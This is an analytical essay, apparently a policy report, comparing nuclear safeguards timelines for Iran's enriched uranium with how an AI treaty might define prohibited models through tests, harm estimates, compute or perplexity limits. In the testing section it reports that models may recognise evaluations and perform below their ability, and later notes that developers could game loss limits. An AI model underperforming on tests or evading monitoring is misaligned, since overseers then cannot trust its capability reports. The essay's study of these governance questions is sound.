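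Cameras and seals provide evidence that does not depend on how accurately anyone can measure plutonium. At some reprocessing plants, seals on the tanks of plutonium solution reveal unauthorised withdrawals, and cameras film spent fuel as it moves from the pond to the area where machines cut it up. But a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to seal or film them all. If a balance comes up 69 kilograms short, inspectors cannot tell from an intact seal on one tank whether the missing plutonium is stuck in a glovebox or has left through an unmonitored pipe, so they still have to find the material and measure it.

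Johnson recommended adding short-notice random inspections at Rokkasho. The value of any such measure also depends on how independent the inspectors are. The IAEA shares its on-site laboratory there with the operator, partly to save money, and this creates an opportunity to tamper with samples.

A leak at THORP, a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, tested near-real-time accounting. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European body that inspected the plant, had described the system as "fully operational". A pipe later leaked about 83 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly 24 SQ. Euratom's timeliness goal, like the IAEA's, was one month, but the plant's own safeguards staff did not notice an anomaly until March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. It took another month to find the leak.

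The accounts did reveal the leak before the plant's safety instruments, several of which were faulty. But nobody was trying to hide this loss, and it was far larger than one SQ. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow new or larger plants of this kind, especially in countries that might want a weapon, until safeguards can meet their own detection goals.

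## Breakout time and the time needed to respond

Timely detection means finding a diversion before the state has finished its weapon components, while timely warning means finding it early enough for other states to stop the work. Inspectors who discover a loss on day 9 of a 10-day conversion have detected it in time but left other states too little time to stop it. Only timely warning meets the buffer condition, *D* + *R* < *C*, because the condition includes the response time, *R*, which is how long governments need to act once they know about the diversion.

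### From an anomaly to a response

Inspectors who find an anomaly first ask the operator and the government to explain it. They may also repeat measurements or request access to other places. This stage took years at Tokai, even though the government was cooperating. It has taken longer in Iran, where inspectors found traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003 (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful. By June 2025 the inspectors' main questions had gone unanswered for more than six years, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States.

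If the explanations don't satisfy the IAEA, its director general reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. He normally does this before each quarterly meeting, but he can report sooner. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, he reported the attack to the Board and the Security Council the same day.

The Board then decides whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Statute requires it to report any non-compliance it finds to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but put off the report to give Iran time to cooperate. It passed up further chances to report in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. On 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding, it voted to report Iran by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. The procedure could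 have gone faster had the Board not chosen to wait, but the case shows how long this step can take when governments hope for a settlement.

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a resolution. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says action is unlikely because Russia and China voted against the report and, in a joint statement with Iran, denied that it had a legal basis.

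The Council did act after the Board first reported Iran in 2006. It told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, imposed sanctions when Iran refused, and had passed six resolutions by 2010. The permanent members largely agreed, but Iran kept enriching while the Council added sanctions. By February 2009, Iran's stock of low enriched uranium was probably large enough to fuel one bomb if enriched further, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*.

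Individual governments can act much faster. Israel's attack began the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Such operations need long preparation, so the true response time is longer than one day. They also raise a legal problem. The director general reminded the Board of resolutions under which armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter.

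*R* therefore depends on the response. It may be days for a military strike that a government has already prepared, and years for sanctions that have to change another government's mind. Anyone who plans inspections to leave time for a response has to decide which response they mean.

A response can also make the next one harder. After the Board criticised Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The Board's criticism was therefore followed by a shorter *C*, because a larger stock of this material brings a state closer to a weapon.

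### What breakout time measures

Governments that negotiate with Iran have mostly used breakout time instead of the IAEA's conversion time. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a 2015 Washington Institute fact sheet by a former senior IAEA safeguards official, defines breakout time as the time required to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. That amount is about 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90%, or one SQ.

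The IAEA sets a conversion time for each type of material and assumes that the state has every plant it needs. Breakout time depends on a particular country's enrichment capacity and on the mass and enrichment of the uranium gas it can feed into its centrifuges, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Breakout time can therefore change from month to month, while the IAEA's table of conversion times stays the same for decades.

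The two measures also end at different points. Conversion time ends with finished metal components, while breakout time usually ends with enough weapon-grade uranium gas, which the state still has to turn into metal and shape. The Wisconsin Project gave both figures for Iran as of October 2015. Iran's roughly 9,000 working centrifuges would in theory have needed 1.6 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Converting its low enriched uranium into one bomb's worth of finished metal would have taken 3–12 months, the same range as in the IAEA's table. The two figures don't conflict, because the second includes the time needed to make the metal components.

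Breakout time covers only the time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb, and a state must also build a working device. Crisis Group, an organisation that studies conflicts, calls the measure "deceptively simple" and lists confusing it with the time needed to build a bomb first among five common misperceptions. *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (JNS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that American intelligence put Iran 9–12 months from a weapon, an estimate unchanged since the strikes of June 2025.

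Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association before the 2015 deal, proposed also considering "effective breakout", the time needed to build a credible nuclear arsenal, because he thought even one weapon was the wrong end point. A government might not risk war or sanctions for a single untested bomb, so this longer period may be a better guide to what it would do. But other governments may not want to rely on that, and weapon-grade uranium is much easier to hide than the plants that made it, so it is more cautious to count only the time needed to produce the material.

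Breakout time also covers a case that a timeliness goal does not, in which a state may openly expel the inspectors, leave the NPT and enrich as fast as possible. North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was withdrawing from the treaty with immediate effect, although the treaty requires three months' notice. In an open dash, *D* is close to zero because everybody knows at once. More frequent inspections would not help, and other states have only the breakout time in which to respond.

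### The one-year target of 2015

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The limits in this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), "were designed around" breakout time, according to *Coming Up Short*, and American officials said repeatedly that the aim was to keep that time at one year.

Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* lists the three main limits:

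- Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, for 15 years
- it could keep a stock equivalent to no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level, for 15 years
- it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for 10 years

The gas is uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight. The permitted 300 kilograms therefore contained about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which 3.67%, or 7.4 kilograms, was uranium-235. One SQ of high enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran could not have made enough material for a bomb from its permitted stock alone, however many centrifuges it had. It would have had to start mostly from natural uranium.

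The stock limit probably contributed more to the one-year breakout time than the limit on centrifuges. Cutting the number of machines from 9,000 to 5,060 would by itself have lengthened breakout time from 1.6 months to about 2.8. Most of the remaining increase must come from losing the head start that the stock provided, since natural uranium needs at least two to three times as much enrichment work as reactor-grade uranium, and often more. The comparison is rough because the official estimate also depended on how well the machines ran and how quickly Iran could rearrange them.

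The limit on enrichment kept the head start from growing. Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran was enriching some uranium to 20%. Under that agreement, it stopped doing so and diluted or converted its 20% stock, which lengthened the breakout time before the main deal began.

A year is a long time compared with the IAEA's timeliness goals. If inspectors noticed a violation within a month, other states would have about 11 months to respond. With a breakout time of four weeks, they would have almost no time. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that Iran could acquire a weapons capability only if it broke out in about four weeks or less. But even 11 months is shorter than the 454 days that the Board later took to report Iran to the Security Council.

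Because diplomacy can be slow, the deal allowed a participant that complained of a serious violation to bring back the suspended UN sanctions after 30 days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. By agreeing on the penalty in advance, the parties had cut the formal part of the response from years to a month. But the sanctions did not persuade Iran to restore the inspectors' access.

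The deal broke down openly rather than through a secret dash for a bomb. The United States withdrew in 2018. From July 2019, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* recounts, the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding one limit after another. In February 2021 Iran also ended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal. Inspectors reported the growth in enrichment as it happened, and the breakout time shrank for about six years. Detection was timely, but governments did not agree on a response that would reverse the trend. A one-year breakout time gives other governments a year to respond only if they start to act when the first limit is broken, rather than when the dash begins.

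### Iran's stock in June 2025

The last IAEA estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. The table uses the masses from the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a quarterly report from November, and converts them into SQ. The IAEA gives each enrichment as "up to" a certain level, so the last two columns are upper limits.

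| Enrichment | Uranium, as gas | Uranium-235 | Number of SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The 440.9 kilograms of uranium in the last row, enriched to 60%, contain 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), or 10.6 SQ at 25 kilograms each. IAEA inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, about 10.4 SQ, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' past operation. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), a joint statement with France and Germany, also reports more than ten SQ, and a total stock of enriched uranium nearly 50 times the deal's limit.

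The uranium at 60% made up less than 5% of the gas by weight but almost two-thirds of the SQ. It was also closest to weapon-grade, since Iran had already removed more than 99% of the unwanted uranium-238 atoms.

The gas is a compound of high enriched uranium, so its conversion time in the IAEA's table is 1–3 weeks and its timeliness goal is one month.

### Seventeen months without verification

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and, for their safety, withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. On 30 July the IAEA wrote to remind Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one SQ of high enriched uranium within one month, so verification was overdue.

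In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran then allowed visits to several undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones, where the IAEA had last accounted for the high enriched uranium. By 12 November the IAEA was calling verification of that uranium "long overdue". On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on the stock, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

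Satellites could partly replace the inspectors. In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran again declined, saying the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks. The images could not show whether the vehicles had carried uranium.

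On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a longer war, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. Inspectors returned to one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), concludes that the agency can provide no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. In the next reporting period, up to the start of September, Iran gave the agency no access to any nuclear facility.

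The latest IAEA report, from 13 November 2026, is confidential, but two news agencies have seen it. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), inspectors visited Bushehr again in mid-September, but the IAEA still could not verify the stock of near-weapon-grade uranium. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks, but stated a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allow. At a Board meeting six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

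By the date of that report, 17 months had passed since the attacks, against a goal of one month. That is more than 20 times the upper end of the conversion time for this material, which is three weeks. Meanwhile, the IAEA kept inspecting the Bushehr reactor at close to its usual quarterly rate, so inspectors had the best access to some of the least urgent material, Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

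The IAEA has never inspected Iran's Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, Iran should have given the IAEA design information as soon as it decided to build the plant. Iran stopped applying this rule in February 2021, although the IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend it on its own.

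Nobody outside Iran can therefore calculate its breakout time with any confidence. The calculation depends on the size and enrichment of the stock and the number of working centrifuges, none of which the IAEA knows. It lost the ability to monitor the workshops that make centrifuges even earlier, in February 2021. Breakout may take a very long time if the stock is under rubble and the centrifuges are wrecked, but it could be quick if Iran has moved both to an unknown site. The IAEA's loss of access made *D* longer and also left *C* uncertain.

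Iran's foreign ministry spokesman denied any non-compliance and attributed the loss of access to the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". This is a serious explanation for the missed inspections, since the IAEA itself withdrew for safety reasons and acknowledges that the situation is unprecedented. But it does not explain the Board's finding of 12 June 2025, which came before the attacks and concerned undeclared sites, or Iran's refusal to let inspectors into many undamaged sites.

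### What a timeliness goal is worth without access

A timeliness goal is a target for the IAEA's own work, and it does not give inspectors access to a site that a government has closed. A stricter goal would not have helped in Iran. With a one-week goal, the IAEA could have called the verification overdue in June 2025 instead of July, but inspectors still could not have seen the stock.

The published goal did give the IAEA a date, so the agency could state 47 days after the attacks began that Iran was late, without having to show that any uranium was missing. Without such a date, a government can describe any delay as reasonable. In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement allows the Board to act on that inability alone.

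However, a missed check is weak evidence of diversion, especially in a war. The longer the gap, the less inspectors can learn when they return. Seals and cameras can show that nobody has touched a store only if they have worked without a break. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and has lost it for all the declared material at the affected sites. Inspectors would have to find and measure the uranium again, and determine whether any missing material was destroyed, buried or hidden. A discrepancy of one SQ would be less than a tenth of the stock enriched to 60%.

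The attacks make Iran an imperfect test of safeguards. In most scenarios the IAEA plans for, the state under inspection breaks the rules first, and no one bombs its plants. But inspections always depend on the host government's consent, and a government planning to build a weapon openly and quickly would also withdraw that consent.

### The case for denying materials

For some materials, these figures imply that even immediate detection would leave too little time to respond. Inspectors cannot find a diversion before it happens, so *D* is at least zero, and if *R* is longer than *C*, *D* + *R* must be too. If a camera detected a diversion of plutonium metal within a second, the Board and the Security Council would still have only about a week to respond, and neither has ever acted against Iran nearly that quickly.

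Timely warning therefore requires shortening *R* or lengthening *C*. Cochran wants to lengthen *C* by keeping states without nuclear weapons from holding the most dangerous materials and plants. He adds two reasons that do not depend on conversion times. A declared enrichment plant is a cover for buying parts for a secret one, since both need the same equipment. Research on reprocessing also trains people in the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium, even when the process never reaches the market. For this second reason he would also forbid small-scale reprocessing research, a ban that goes well beyond what the argument about time requires.

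The IAEA's Statute contains a milder measure. For the projects and agreements it covers, the agency may require states to deposit with it any separated plutonium or other special fissionable material beyond what they need for specified peaceful uses. A state would keep its plants but could not build up a stock. The 2015 deal similarly capped Iran's stock and left it some centrifuges. In later talks, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a "zero-zero" proposal, under which Iran would hold no enriched material and do no enrichment for some period.

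States that want to keep these technologies point to Article IV of the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" to develop peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Iran has long argued that this right includes enrichment. It says non-nuclear-weapon states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to the technology, and that nobody may now take that access away. INFCIRC/153 partly supports this argument because it requires the IAEA to apply safeguards without hampering a state's economic and technological development.

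Article IV makes the right conditional on complying with the ban on acquiring weapons. The treaty does not name enrichment or reprocessing, and governments disagree about whether a state keeps the full right while it is in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran's opponents can also point out that the Bushehr reactor runs on imported fuel. Iran can reply that a country that imports fuel depends on a few suppliers, who can cut it off in a dispute.

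The objection about discrimination is harder to answer. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have enrichment plants and no nuclear weapons, and Cochran's rule would close those plants while the five nuclear-weapon states kept theirs. A rule that exempted trusted countries would avoid these closures, but someone would have to decide whom to trust, and many governments disliked the state-level concept for that reason. Iran gained a further argument from the attacks of 2025 and 2026. In November 2026 it pressed the IAEA to keep information about its nuclear programme confidential, and other states may now wonder whether their declarations to inspectors could help someone choose targets.

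A narrower ban would be easier to defend. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched up to 60%. A rule against producing such material would barely affect other members and would still allow ordinary reactor fuel. A state with a large commercial plant could still reach weapon-grade uranium within weeks, so the rule would also need limits on stocks or capacity. Governments would also have to enforce it, and they watched Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium grow for four years before anyone stopped it.

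## What an AI agreement would measure: prohibited models, warning levels and quantities

The buffer argument assumes that the agreement defines the forbidden end point and that reaching it takes a measurable quantity of something scarce. Both assumptions hold fairly well for nuclear safeguards. The end point is an explosive device, and no state can make one without kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

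An AI agreement would need counterparts to the nuclear safeguards terms. A prohibited model is one with capabilities that the agreement forbids. A warning-level model is a permitted model near enough to the prohibited level to trigger closer monitoring. These definitions don't specify which capabilities count or how to establish that a model has them. Developers and researchers have suggested judging a model by its test results, its expected harm, its effect on the speed of AI research, or the compute used to train it.

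### Capabilities shown in tests

Testing a model is the most direct approach. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the thresholds published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, looking for a common minimum for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

For cyberattacks, they propose testing models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. A model crosses the line when its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed it. Of the models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

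Under this rule, whether a model counts as dangerous depends partly on how many attempts it gets. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of crossing the line in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Anterola and colleagues do want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance.

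Success rates also rise steadily with the token budget, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens, so a model that fails every attempt might succeed with a larger budget. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform below their ability. Passing such a test is strong evidence that a model has the capability, but failing it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

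Companies can reach different decisions from the same test results. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for cyber risk and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network, but it had no cyber threshold to cross because Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from its policy two months earlier.

Many researchers doubt that anyone can write a good threshold. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees were split on whether to set red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

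Their main doubt was whether red lines could be specified well. One forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the actual risk. Others thought that verification would be very hard, or that a line would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. Five clearly preferred transparency rules, such as mandatory reporting. A former company researcher saw merit in both positions and called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The 25 were not a random sample, and another 157 people who were invited did not take part, so the split is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

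Anthropic has run into the specification problem. Its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that this wording, read literally, already described many models. It concluded that its new model had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording.

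The IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a state can build a bomb with less than the 8 kilograms of plutonium it specifies. This is tolerable because the NPT bans the weapon itself, and inspectors use the SQ only to decide how intensively to inspect. An AI agreement could similarly define prohibited models by capability and use a cruder number to plan inspections. That number would still need a reasonably stable relation to the capability.

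### Expected harm

A threshold could also depend on how much damage a model would probably do. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the results for all types of attack.

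Their example is a model with the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview that anyone can use over the internet. It would add about $68 billion a year to the roughly $500 billion in harm from cybercrime without AI. To get the added harm below $1 billion, a benchmark they borrow from Californian law, the developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of the public level.

These figures are illustrative. Even the best-supported input, the $500 billion, has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and most of the other inputs are the authors' own estimates. The figures also leave out any benefit to defenders.

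A more basic problem with using expected harm to define a ban is that it depends on who can use the model. The same model might be unacceptable if released publicly but acceptable inside the company that made it. That distinction is useful for regulating releases, but an agreement meant to keep certain models from existing needs a definition that applies before anyone decides about release. Anterola and colleagues do not make their own cyber threshold depend on the dollar figures.

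For biological weapons, they could not set a minimum. There are almost no sophisticated modern attacks from which to estimate any of the three terms, and no existing test is hard enough, independently validated and broad enough to cover the whole process. The three companies' wording is most alike for these weapons, at least for the lower of their thresholds, but it still doesn't give an inspector anything to measure.

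### A speed-up of AI research

All three companies also have a threshold for AI that accelerates AI development. OpenAI's refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate of progress that the company may "observe or expect". Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

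The first two add the same amount of progress. A doubled rate for one year adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year of normal progress, and a fivefold rate for three months adds (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 year. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum, under which a model crosses the line if it causes progress at five times the normal rate or more for at least three months.

Progress is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored about 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The normal rate, calculated from two earlier Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, is 16.4 points a year. Progress to Mythos Preview was therefore 2.66 times the normal rate, which was not enough to cross the line.

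The result depends heavily on which years count as normal. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Anterola and colleagues took their normal rate almost entirely from the faster period. At the earlier pace, the normal rate would be about 16.4 / 1.9 = 8.6 points a year, and the ratio for Mythos Preview would be about 5, right at the threshold. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic and Epoch AI use different sets of tests. Companies have also chosen different baselines in practice. OpenAI's threshold refers to 2024, while earlier versions of Anthropic's used 2018–2024.

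A speed-up can also be seen only across a series of models, after at least three months of faster progress. By then the developer already has the model the agreement was supposed to prevent. The index does not show whether AI caused the speed-up either, since more chips or staff could have the same effect. The measure is therefore better suited to a warning than to a ban.

### Training compute as a stand-in

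A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but not its test scores, its harm or its effect on research. Inspectors could therefore stop a forbidden training run before the model exists. This is the main reason most draft agreements rely on compute.

The most detailed draft is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their proposal has two thresholds:

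- above 10^24 FLOP, new training runs are prohibited
- from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, training runs need approval and monitoring

Neither would apply to smaller runs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list two further limits from the same draft, which would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and require monitoring of chip clusters the size of 16 H100s (a widely used NVIDIA AI chip) or larger.

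Other proposals are far more permissive. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre would ban it only above 10^27, as would Miotti and colleagues. The strictest and loosest bans therefore differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas the plutonium values in the dispute over the SQ, 1 and 8 kilograms, differed by a factor of eight.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Several models already exceeded it in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would let people keep using these models but forbid anyone to train new ones above the limit, so its end point is a forbidden activity.

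The compute used in pretraining, the first, long training run, is also a weaker indicator than it once was of what the finished model can do. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason at length before answering. A law that counts only pretraining compute would miss these improvements.

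### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026). At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and the perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

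Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone, and would then set the next limit. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

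Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a better training algorithm, it can make a stronger model with the same compute. The improvement would lower the model's perplexity but would not change how the model counts against a compute limit.

Comparing losses between companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, so a difference of this size would matter a lot. Measuring the loss per character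 would solve this problem, though the companies would also have to agree on the test text.

A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at nearly the same level, although they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and from models that reason at length. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so measuring either stage alone would miss some of the progress.

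Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

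Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse using almost no extra resources and without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would be misleadingly high. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a company's promise to write a good safety argument.

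Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. He thinks this could carry a greater risk of models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. Reactor designers responded to the 20% line for uranium enrichment by settling at 19.75%. AI developers could likewise stay close to a perplexity limit, but they could also improve their models in ways that perplexity does not measure.

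How much they could gain is uncertain, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an estimate for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, and companies facing a cap would put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

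Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additional measures cover more of the risk, but they bring back the difficulties of testing and of choosing a baseline. Perplexity would therefore be more useful as one of several warning signs than as the definition of a prohibited model.

### Warning levels in existing policies

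Several organisations already use two levels. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, published a risk management framework with yellow and red lines. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where developers may release it with routine monitoring. If it crosses the yellow line, they should strengthen safeguards and restrict its use, and if it crosses the red line, they should suspend its development or deployment. Of the existing schemes, this one comes closest to separating warning-level models from prohibited ones.

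Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model without further safeguards could cause severe harm. Its early-warning tests have alert thresholds below these levels, so that staff can prepare before a model reaches them. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. An agreement could treat a warning-level model in much the same way.

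OpenAI's two levels are "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

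Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a series of safety levels and committed the company to pausing training if a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready. Its tests had a safety margin measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Version 3.2, from April 2026, still has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for faster AI research, but for the weapons thresholds it no longer specifies in advance which test results would count as a crossing. Instead, the developer has to make "a compelling argument" that the risk has not significantly increased, and Anthropic gives its judgement in the report it publishes with each model.

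Crossing a threshold in a company policy usually triggers more safeguards, whereas an agreement would forbid the model. Each company also judges its own models and can change its thresholds. But the policies show that a company can apply a threshold without proof that a model has crossed it. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological risk without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4. The SQ is defined similarly, as an amount of material for which nobody can exclude the possibility of making a bomb.

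### Looking for an AI significant quantity

The second premise requires a quantity that inspectors can track. Nuclear material works because it is scarce and measurable, it does not multiply or vanish, and the amount needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same for decades. Each of the three candidates for AI lacks at least one of these properties.

| | Scarce | Measurable | Conserved | Stable relation to the end point |
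|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes | Yes, with some error | Yes, apart from decay | Fairly stable |
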